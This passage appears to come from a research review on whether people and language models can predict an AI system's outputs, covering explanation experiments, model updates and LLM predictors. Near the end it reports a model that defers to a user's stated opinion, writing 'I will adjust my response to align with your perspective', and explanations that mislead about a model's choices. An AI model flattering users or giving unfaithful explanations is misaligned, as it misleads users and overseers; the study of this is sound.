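The company's supervisors may not notice when the provider updates the expense model. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had people search facial recognition results for matches to historical photographs. The results came from one of two models, released four years apart, and the model could change from one photograph to the next without warning. People had difficulty noticing the change. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification website could switch between the models themselves, and they developed conflicting theories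 about how the two differed.

The company should start by running the new version on every item, as many times as it ran the old one, to make a new answer key. It should do this while the old version is still available, so that it can run both on any new claims it adds.

It can then sort the items by whether the answer changed. Suppose the answer stayed the same on 28 of the 40 items and changed on 12. The table shows the results for a supervisor who makes the same predictions as before.

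| Items | Right on the old key | Right on the new key |
|---|---:|---:|
| 28 with the same answer | 21 | 21 |
| 12 with a changed answer | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |

The 28 unchanged items can link the two versions of the test. If last year's supervisors got 65% of them right and this year's get 70%, this year's group is probably better at predicting what the two versions have in common. The company can then estimate how hard the 12 items with new answers and any new items are, and put them on the same scale.

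This works only if the links are as hard as they were before, and their difficulty can change even when the model's usual answer doesn't. The model may have refused a claim in 95% of runs before the update and in 65% afterwards. Refusal is still its usual answer, but supervisors who have watched it approve similar claims now expect an approval. The company should therefore leave out items where the share of runs giving the usual answer has changed a lot, and Karvonen and colleagues' limit of 15 points seems a sensible starting point.

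The company should also check the links against people's answers. If supervisors did slightly better on most links this year but much worse on one, that item has probably drifted, and the company should stop using it as a link and recalculate. Detecting drift in a single item takes many people. If 70 out of 100 people got an item right last year and 50 out of 100 do this year, the drop is about three standard errors. With 28 links and the usual 5% threshold, one or two will appear to have drifted just by chance, so the company should use a stricter threshold. Five supervisors are too few for this check, but the larger group of employees who calibrated the original test could answer the links again.

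Links can also become easier because people remember them. A supervisor who would normally get 65% right but remembers the answers to 8 of the 40 items will score about 72%, a gain as large as the standard error of the whole test. Peh and colleagues note that programs with secure tests publish their frameworks but keep the items and answer keys secret, and that computerized tests can limit how often each item appears. The company has so few supervisors that the same people will see the same items every year. It should not tell them which items they got right, and it should replace some of the links each time. If supervisors who have taken the test before do better than newcomers on old items but not on new ones, the old items have probably leaked or been remembered.

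Even perfect links can't show whether a supervisor has learned what changed in the new version, because the company chose links that the update didn't affect. In the table above, the supervisor still gets 75% of the links right but only 3 of the 12 changed items.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines when an update is compatible with a user's existing beliefs about an AI. The new version must be right on every input where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. So an update can be incompatible even if it makes the model more accurate overall, if it introduces mistakes on claims that supervisors have stopped checking.

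A prediction test needs a stricter definition, because improvements can also make a supervisor's knowledge out of date. If the new version reads employees' notes and approves the €70 client dinner, it has made no new mistake, but a supervisor who learned that the model overlooks notes will wrongly predict a refusal. The new version may also have its own weakness, such as believing any note that mentions a client, which the old items may not reveal.

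After each update, the company should draw a fresh sample of claims from the files and look for new kinds of mistakes. It should report scores on the links separately from scores on the changed and new items. If the update changes most of the answers, the company will learn little about the new version from the few remaining links and should start a new scale.

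## What experiments on explanations and prediction have found

Most experiments in which people predict an AI system's output were designed to compare explanations rather than people. Four of the main ones date from 2020 and 2021 and used classifiers far simpler than today's language models. Those classifiers are outdated, but later experiments, including Hong and Roth's, borrowed from the four experiments' designs.

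### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labeled short film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one classifier and one kind of explanation. Ten students came back for a second test with a different classifier and explanation. In total, the study collected 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

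LIME listed the words or attributes that pushed a prediction up or down. Anchor gave a condition that nearly guaranteed the same prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. The decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. The prototype method showed a similar example and the features that mattered most. A composite explanation combined all four.

The table shows students' accuracy before they saw explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The left half groups the responses by classifier and the right half groups the same responses by task.

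| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward items | Counterfactual items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, with *p*-values of 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes. But the table contains 20 comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of them to be significant by chance. Hase and Bansal mention no correction for this. A simple one (Bonferroni) divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Even if we count only the ten in one half of the table, the threshold becomes 0.005, and neither result meets it. Hase and Bansal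 call both results clear improvements, but I would treat them as tentative until a new experiment tests them.

The groups were also tiny, with about four students for each of the ten combinations of classifier and explanation, because there were only 39 tests in total. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's 11-point gain runs from 2.4 to 20.1 points. Hase and Bansal calculated it by repeatedly resampling both students and items, which is right in principle because both are samples. But with only four students, this method underestimates the variance between students by about a quarter on average, so an accurate interval would probably be wider.

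The prototype method is itself a classifier, so students in the prototype group were apparently predicting a different system from the other students. Their gain may still be real, but it doesn't show that prototypes would help people predict the classifier that LIME explained.

One item shows how an explanation can help. The classifier labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An algorithm then replaced some words with similar ones, including "sucks" with "bothers". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights, and both words were still there, which correctly suggested that the label would stay positive. Students who saw LIME or prototype explanations got five of six answers right, compared with three of six before they saw the explanations.

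In the other item, the algorithm changed several words in a positive review of a "bittersweet" film, and the label became negative. LIME had given the changed words almost no weight, so a student who trusted it would have expected the label to stay the same. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right. Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write some of these altered sentences, so students who score well on them might not do as well on ordinary reviews.

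Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier made its prediction. These ratings didn't reliably indicate how useful an explanation was. On film reviews, accuracy with an explanation rated 5 was somewhere between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher than with one rated 4, and the range for incomes was almost the same. These ranges don't rule out a useful relationship, because at the upper limit, accuracy would be about 15 points higher with an explanation rated 6 than with one rated 3.

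The top row of the table may be the most interesting for the study of human understanding. Balancing limits the obvious strategies to 50% accuracy, yet students reached 63% to 71% before they saw any explanations. That lead over 50% is larger than the gain from almost any explanation. Some of it probably came from studying plain examples, and some may have come from students misjudging the same reviews as the classifier. Hase and Bansal didn't ask students to label the reviews themselves, so the two effects can't be separated.

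### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on seven new ones without heat maps. They did this three times, making 21 scored predictions in total. About 30 people saw each of six kinds of heat map, while one other group saw no heat map and another saw an irrelevant one.

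The researchers calculate *Utility* by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them. On the husky and wolf photographs, people who had studied heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% over the three rounds, and those without heat maps averaged 61.6%, so the Utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. The table shows accuracy instead because a ratio doesn't show the starting point. An increase from 50% to 60% gives the same ratio, 1.2, as an increase from 75% to 90%.

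| Task | People | Without heat maps | With the best heat maps | Methods significantly better than none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Husky or wolf | 242 | 61.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 240 | 75.2% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox | 241 | 59.9% | 60.0% (Saliency) | None |

These results are better protected against chance findings than Hase and Bansal's, because Colin and colleagues used Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of methods compared within each task. But their analysis treats only the participants as a sample, so its conclusions apply only to the photographs tested. The fox result, for example, comes from one classifier and one pair of species.

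Irrelevant heat maps gave people no advantage on the husky and fox tasks and at most a slight one on the leaf task, so extra attention is unlikely to explain the gains from real heat maps.

The best method depended on the task. The husky classifier relied on the background, which Grad-CAM's coarse heat maps made easy to see. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins or edges. The fine-grained Saliency maps did about as well as any other method on the leaf task, though they had been among the least useful on the husky task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map is more useful when its level of detail matches that of the features the classifier uses.

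The researchers also suggest why no method helped people with the foxes. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether pointed or broad ears count as evidence for a kit fox. To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. On the foxes, every method scored at least 0.378 for similarity, and most scores on the other tasks were lower. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves and still helped people significantly, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

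The leaf task is hard to interpret as a test of whether people understand a classifier. Colin and colleagues balanced the other two tasks so that the classifier was right half the time, but they left this one unbalanced because ordinary people know little about leaves. However, people could learn to tell the two plant families apart during the experiment. If the classifier was usually right, anyone who learned this would predict its answers well without knowing which features it used.

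The experiment also provides little information about individuals, because the standard error for someone who gets 60% of 21 items right is about 11 percentage points. Colin and colleagues analyzed data from 723 of 1,150 people, after excluding those who failed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions or an attention check. Those exclusions make sense when comparing heat maps, but a company can't assume that its supervisors would all pass these checks.

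### Predicting with the explanation in view

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people, with 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four heat maps, one for each of four possible species. They had to predict which species the classifier had chosen, without seeing any species' names.

With Grad-CAM, people were right 69% of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly and 54% of the time when it hadn't. With another method, BagNet, they were right 50% and 30% of the time in the same two cases. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

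These figures can't be compared with Colin and colleagues' results, because the number of options differed and Kim and colleagues left the heat maps visible during the test. For BagNet, the correct answer is always the species with the strongest heat map, so the task tests whether people can identify the reddest heat map. Someone could do this perfectly without being able to predict how the classifier would label another bird. Kim and colleagues also had no group without heat maps, because with the species names hidden, that group would have had no basis for choosing.

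The study is still useful because it reports how much individual scores varied, which lets us roughly estimate their reliability. Every percentage for this task is a multiple of 0.4, as it would be if 50 people each answered five items of each kind. In that case, luck alone would give the scores for correctly identified birds with Grad-CAM a standard deviation of about 21 points. The actual standard deviation was 32 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.74. The same calculation gives about 0.40 for misidentified birds.

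A reliability of 0.74 is surprisingly high for five items, but it doesn't show that they measure understanding. Some participants may have read the heat maps carefully while others clicked through, and differences in effort can be as consistent as differences in knowledge.

In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the classifier was right. On the bird photographs, they accepted 54% to 67% of its wrong predictions, depending on the explanation method. An overseer who accepted wrong predictions this often would do badly on any test in which half the items are mistakes.

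### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to predict a system's output and also to change it. The systems were two classifiers that decide whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural language model from 2018. Both classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

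The 173 participants first guessed how the classifier had labeled a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in its label, or reversed it, without changing what the review said about the stay. Most groups saw explanations in the form of highlighted words on the 20 training reviews, but no group saw them on the 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so people had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

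The linear model's explanations came from its own word weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. A third group saw word weights from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The last group saw those weights and the 20 words the student associated most strongly with each label.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
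|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear model, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear model, word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

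No explanation reliably improved people's guesses, but the word lists improved their edits. People who had seen the lists reversed two and a half times as many labels as people who had seen no explanation, and they used words they remembered from the lists in nearly one in five edits during the test.

The word lists are the only explanation with a clear benefit in the test phase. Arora and colleagues call the linear model's three-point gain in the last column significant at the 5% level, but the interval from their regression runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points. The interval for the student's word weights also includes zero.

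The group with the word lists was the best at changing BERT's output but no better than the control group at predicting it. This is good evidence that the two skills differ. A person can change a label using a few known words, but has to weigh the whole review to predict it.

Arora and colleagues conclude that future studies should use editing tasks, because these reveal differences between explanations that prediction tasks don't. That is a fair argument for using editing tasks to compare explanations, but the editing score has a serious weakness as a test of overseers. Participants saw the classifier's confidence change as they typed, even during the test, and made about 7.5 edits per review, so someone could improve the score by trial and error without predicting the effect of any edit.

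The control group predicted BERT's answers correctly 57% of the time, about what we would expect if they had ignored the classifier and just judged for themselves whether each review was fake. If people judge reviews with 60% accuracy, BERT with 90%, and their errors are independent, their answers would match about 58% of the time. So there is no sign that these participants knew anything about BERT that helped them predict it, although each had watched it respond to about 225 versions of the reviews. Some learning could have gone unnoticed, because the 60% comes from other people in an earlier study and the scores include guesses from the start of training.

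### Predicting a chatbot's personality

The 80 participants in *Neural Transparency* each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting with it, they predicted eight aspects of its personality on scales from 0 to 10, such as how empathetic or sycophantic it would be. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

The researchers scored the predictions using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each trait, they gave the model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to show compassion or to stay detached, and collected 400 replies to situations like a friend losing a job. They averaged the activations separately for replies that did and didn't show the trait, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents the trait. They compared each participant's prediction with how far that participant's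 prompt moved the model's activations in this direction.

By this key, people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They expected too much honesty, encouragement and humor, and too little seriousness and sycophancy. The 11 errors come from eight questions, so some of them overlap. Someone who expects too much honesty, for instance, also expects too little sycophancy, because the two are opposite ends of one scale.

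The more basic problem is that the key measures activations rather than behavior, and nobody scored how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbots' replies to participants were. The researchers did check their key, but against prompts that another language model had written to express a trait at a level from 1 to 5. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the key for five traits, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The key therefore reflects what a prompt asks for, more closely for some traits than others, but this check doesn't show how the chatbot will act after ten minutes of conversation.

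The sizes of people's errors are especially hard to interpret. The researchers set the ends of the scale using the most extreme prompts they generated, and a participant who rates empathy 9 out of 10 has no way of knowing that. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A participant who overestimated the chatbot's honesty according to these scores might therefore have been right about it.

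The order of people's predictions is more reliable evidence, because stretching the scale doesn't change it. Predictions correlated positively with the key for all 15 traits. But these scores can't be used to rank participants, because each person predicted a different chatbot, so some had easier items than others.

One comment suggests that the activations contain useful information. A participant who had asked for truth and honesty noticed that the display of trait scores showed little weight on those traits, and the chatbot then made a false statement. The researchers saved every conversation, so raters could still score the replies for each trait and test how often the display predicts the chatbot's behavior.

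The display couldn't have improved the predictions, because participants saw it only after making them. Those who saw it trusted their chatbot slightly more at the end than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. The difference in trust was the only significant one in ten comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

### Newer experiments

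Most of the newer experiments also do not use the strongest current models. Hong and Roth's participants predicted GPT-4's behavior, and several other teams used systems simple enough that the researchers knew exactly how they worked.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compares what people believed about an algorithm with what it was designed to do. Participants who fully identified the algorithm's objective correctly predicted 97.5% of its behavior, and those who came close predicted 90%. Identifying the objective was harder than using it to make predictions. In the conditions that the researchers expected to be predictable, 61% of participants identified it or came close, compared with fewer than 1% in the other conditions.

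But many people also predicted well with a partly or completely wrong idea of the objective. This is direct evidence for the earlier worry that someone can anticipate a system's behavior without knowing the reasons for it. Nearly everyone who understood the algorithm would have had a high prediction score, but so would a good number of people who didn't.

How people reason may affect their predictions as much as the information they see. In one task in *Rules or Weights?*, people predicted an AI's decisions about mushrooms. Those who checked one attribute after another against thresholds were right 63% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one. Those who estimated a total were right 61% of the time without an explanation and 65% with one. The larger gain for the first group suggests that an average benefit can hide large differences between people, though the groups may also have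 differed in other ways, including the kind of explanation they saw.

A study closer to current systems, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), asked 80 people 50 questions each about language models' written reasoning. In one question, the model works out how far a runner sprints, and participants choose which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change a later one. This counterfactual question tests whether people understand the model's reasoning, instead of whether they can predict its final answer. The study found that people misinterpret these texts. Fifty questions with four options each also test an individual better than most of the older designs, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points for someone who guesses.

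Agents act in a sequence, so testing predictions about them requires a different kind of item. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three complete runs by a scripted agent in a simple grid world, then the first 20 steps of another run, and predicted the agent's next five moves. The same format could work for an AI agent that edits files or browses the web. But the five predictions wouldn't count as independent items, because someone who has mistaken the agent's goal may get them all wrong.

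*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) addresses the problem of too many comparisons by preregistering forward simulation accuracy on 20 test items as its main outcome. During the test, participants saw the explanation but not the AI's decision, so the scores measure how well people can use an explanation, as they do in Kim and colleagues' study.

### How the designs compare

The table covers the five experiments described in most detail.

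| Study | Scored items per person | Balance | Check on the floor | Reliability of individual scores | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 16 or 32 per task | By label, correctness and flips | Predictions before explanations | Not reported | Data, code and models |
| Colin and colleagues | 21 | By correctness, except for leaves | Groups with no heat maps or irrelevant ones | Not reported | Data and code |
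| Kim and colleagues | Apparently 5 for right and 5 for wrong outputs | Right and wrong outputs reported separately | Comparison with guessing | Not reported (about 0.74 and 0.40 for Grad-CAM on birds) | Study code |
| Arora and colleagues | 30 guesses, 10 test edits | Not by correctness | Group with no explanations | Not reported | Study code |
| *Neural Transparency* | 8 ratings of one chatbot | None | None | Not reported | None found |

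These teams were comparing groups, so they didn't need to report how reliable individual scores were. Without that information, we can't tell how much of a participant's score would recur on new items. The experiments also only partly check what people could score without knowing the system. Comparing against a group without explanations measures what explanations add, but not how much of the remaining score reflects knowledge of the system.

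### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that people's impressions are a poor guide to how well they predict. The ratings from Hase and Bansal's students didn't track accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found that plausibility didn't either. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident while improving by only two points. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning their scores. These studies used different systems, participants and questions, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one set of items.

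Another recurring finding is that no explanation method helps everywhere. Grad-CAM was the best method for wolves and the worst for foxes. LIME may have helped with incomes, but it had no measurable effect for film or hotel reviews. For hotel reviews, Arora and colleagues' interval for its effect on guesses runs from −5.5 to 5.4 points. Rong and colleagues found similarly mixed results across the studies they surveyed.

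Most of the large gains come from one experiment each: LIME on incomes, prototypes on counterfactual items, and the word lists for BERT. LIME's gain was also measured on a single set of income records, whereas Arora and colleagues used five sets of test reviews. The wolf result has more support, because the researchers who introduced LIME had already found that explanations help people notice a classifier's reliance on the background. In the wolf experiment and the study of complex algorithms, people did best when a short rule described most of what the system did. Such a rule may rarely describe most of a language model's behavior, so gains of 20 points from an explanation would be surprising for current systems.

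Existing data could supply some of the missing evidence. Colin and colleagues released responses from about 240 people per task. If everyone in a task saw the same photographs, that is enough to estimate each photograph's difficulty to within about one logit, even though guessing is right half the time. The same data would show how reliably 21 items distinguish between people who studied the same kind of heat map.

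## Using language models in place of human predictors

Most of the experiments with people were small, because people are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the predictor, which let them run 24,560 versions of an experiment, each with 20 test items, for about $7.

An *LLM predictor* is a language model that does the prediction task in place of a person. How closely it must resemble a person depends on its use. A test developer can use one to screen draft items for faults, and it does little harm if the LLM reasons unlike a person, because people will pilot the items anyway. A researcher can use one to rank explanations by how much they raise its accuracy, but the ranking is useful only if the explanations would rank in the same order when tested on people. Using the LLM's score in place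 of human scores is the most demanding use, because the LLM must be right about as often as people are, and on the same items.

Poché and colleagues used LLM predictors to rank methods. They wrote that these predictors don't replace studies with people, and conceded that they had no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested how much a model's explanation of its answer helps LLMs predict its other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the start of 2026. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five LLMs then predicted the model's answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

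A gain of 5 points means more when accuracy starts at 90% than when it starts at 60%, because there is less left to gain. *Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%. The gain was 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so NSG is 36.5%. This means the explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by a little over a third. This NSG was the highest of the 18 results, and the lowest was 11.0%, for the even smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

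NSG varied widely by topic. Across all the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

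Some wrong predictions were unavoidable, because Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question and models don't always repeat their answers. They ran two of the models many times to find the score from always predicting the most likely answer. This would give an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but Qwen's explanations provided 46% of the attainable improvement and Gemma's provided 38%.

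### The gain depends on the predictor

The table shows the five predictors' accuracy, averaged over the target models. The NSG column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | NSG | Predicts a change when there is none (no explanation) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% | 35.4% |
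| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% | 17.2% |

The two stronger predictors gained about half as many points as the others. Normalizing reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, so NSGs from different predictors aren't comparable.

This may be because all five predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't (last column), and the weaker ones did so most. Explanations cut Qwen3-32B's rate of this mistake from 38.8% to 20.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 17.2% to 11.8%. So part of the gain comes from correcting the predictor's tendency to expect a change. A person who already expects the answer to stay the same would gain less from the same explanation.

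An explanation can also help by giving information about the task. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models), so the replacements were almost as useful as the models' own explanations.

Hong and Roth found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama by 24 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which an overseer who knows the subject may already have.

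### When the predictor solves the task itself

ConSim's target systems were text classifiers, such as one that labels short biographies by occupation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended ConSim's experiments with four newer LLM predictors.

In one condition, the predictor received only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations and none of the classifier's predictions. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

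The classifier was right on half the items, so a predictor that always named the right class would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the predictor must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Shared errors thus accounted for at least 20 points of that score, and they raise the floor for human overseers too. Ambiguous texts may have misled both models in the same way. Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong, in which case two models that both gave the correct answer would seem to share a mistake.

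Explanations changed the scores very little. For the class "dentist", one explanation method listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the class, while another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method's explanations on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

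Three of the four predictors did slightly better with explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse. The gains were clearest for texts that are hard to classify, such as comments that could express either anger or annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors mostly relied on what they already knew about the task, though they don't claim that the explanations went unused.

The original ConSim experiments hid the class names to prevent this, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0" and the predictor had to work out what Class_0 meant from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can reveal the name. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented a useless explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" when the classifier predicts "surgeon". The predictor can then infer that Class_0 means surgeon and go back to solving the task itself.

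The useless explanation outperformed every real explanation method. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "performs operations" reveals the class as clearly as "surgeon" does.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation like this one in any study that hides class names, so that researchers can see how much leaking is worth. They also recommend:

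- using more of the classifier's mistakes as test items
- choosing new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't already solve
- using several predictors, favoring the better ones, and reporting each one's results separately
- repeating the experiment on enough random samples, and reporting the size of effects as well as their statistical significance.

When a test includes more of the AI system's mistakes and there are only two classes, a predictor can score well by always choosing the wrong answer. Researchers should report that strategy's score too.

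The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so they were far weaker than today's best models. A stronger predictor might make better use of explanations, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without them.

### LLM predictors beside people

Hong and Roth's study tested two LLM predictors as well as 28 volunteers, so their results can be compared directly. On average, step-by-step reasoning raised the weaker LLM's accuracy by 0.302, and explanations that GPT-4 or another model gave after answering raised it by 0.315. The stronger LLM's accuracy rose by 0.149 and 0.156 respectively, while people's rose by only 0.020.

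The LLMs' average gains were 7 to 16 times as large as people's, but the averages cover different conditions. The LLMs predicted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, while people predicted only GPT-4, on follow-ups to 50 starter questions.

Scoring may also explain some of the difference. The LLMs first judged whether they had enough information to infer the answer, and Hong and Roth report how often the LLMs guessed. People had to guess every time. Without explanations, the weaker LLM got 40.5% of the questions with added facts right. That is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to answer counted as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a predictor that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%. If explanations make it answer every question with the same 80% accuracy, its score doubles even though its predictions are no more accurate.

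Explanations also made the LLMs less likely to repeat the starter answer. When GPT-4 had been wrong about the starter question, LLMs given explanations repeated its answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often on follow-ups written by language models. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had the opposite fault of expecting the answer to change too often. Explanations raised accuracy in both studies, but partly by correcting different faults, and people may not share either fault to the same degree.

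Comparing single predictions avoids the problem of different averages. On the questions that people answered, the LLM gave the same yes or no as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The LLM's agreement rate would be easier to judge if we knew how often two people agree, and it may be too low if the LLM sometimes declined to answer. Even so, an LLM that disagrees with people on about four predictions in ten can't show which items people will get right.

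### Which uses the evidence supports

LLM predictors are most useful for screening draft items, where they don't have to behave like people. The expense company could give an LLM the policy and the 40 claims, but none of the model's decisions. If the LLM predicts 28 of the 40 correctly, a supervisor who knows nothing about the model might do as well, and the company should look for items that can be predicted without knowing the model. The company could also show the LLM only the description of each change, without the claim, to check whether the wording gives the answer away.

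In Hong and Roth's study, people struggled with the free rewrites that language models had judged easy, so the company shouldn't rely on an LLM to decide which items to drop as too easy or too hard.

The evidence is mixed on whether LLMs can replace people in ranking explanations. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation with seven LLMs in place of the participants. The LLMs reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this was a single study in one domain, and that practitioners usually need to rank several explanations. It compares 14 models' rankings of explanations with the results of five human studies.

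*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also explains that whether LLMs rank explanations in the same order as people depends on how the LLM's errors compare with the true difference between explanations. Suppose one explanation helps people by 6 points and another by 2. If the LLM overstates both gains by 14 points, its estimates are 20 and 16, and the order is still right. If it overstates the first by 8 and the second by 14, its estimates are 14 and 16, and the order is wrong. Explanations often differ by only a few points in human studies, so an error that varies by 6 points between explanations can reverse a ranking.

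LLM predictors tend to agree with each other. In ConSim, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models all ranked the same method first. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors ranked the 18 models similarly (coefficient of concordance 0.75, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). But LLMs with shared tendencies can agree with each other and still differ from people. It seems reasonable to use LLM predictors to pick two or three explanations to test on people, and then to choose between those based on the human results.

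The evidence doesn't support using LLM scores in place of human scores. The gains for LLMs and humans differ too much in size, and their individual predictions match too rarely. The company also can't use an LLM to learn how its five supervisors differ. A thousand runs would measure the LLM's own accuracy very precisely but wouldn't help the company decide which supervisor to put in charge.

### Training explanations to raise the score

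Developers can also train a model to write explanations that help an LLM predictor, as in Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training. The model answers a question and a changed version of it, writing out its reasoning. An LLM predictor reads the reasoning for the first question and predicts the answer to the second. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the predictor succeed. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful less likely.

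This worked very well for planted cues, such as the remark about a Stanford professor's opinion. Before training, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the cases where the cue had no effect.

In one example, someone asks whether it was a big deal to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model argued that the offense was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The model is as deferential as before, but a reader can now predict what it would have said without the user's opinion.

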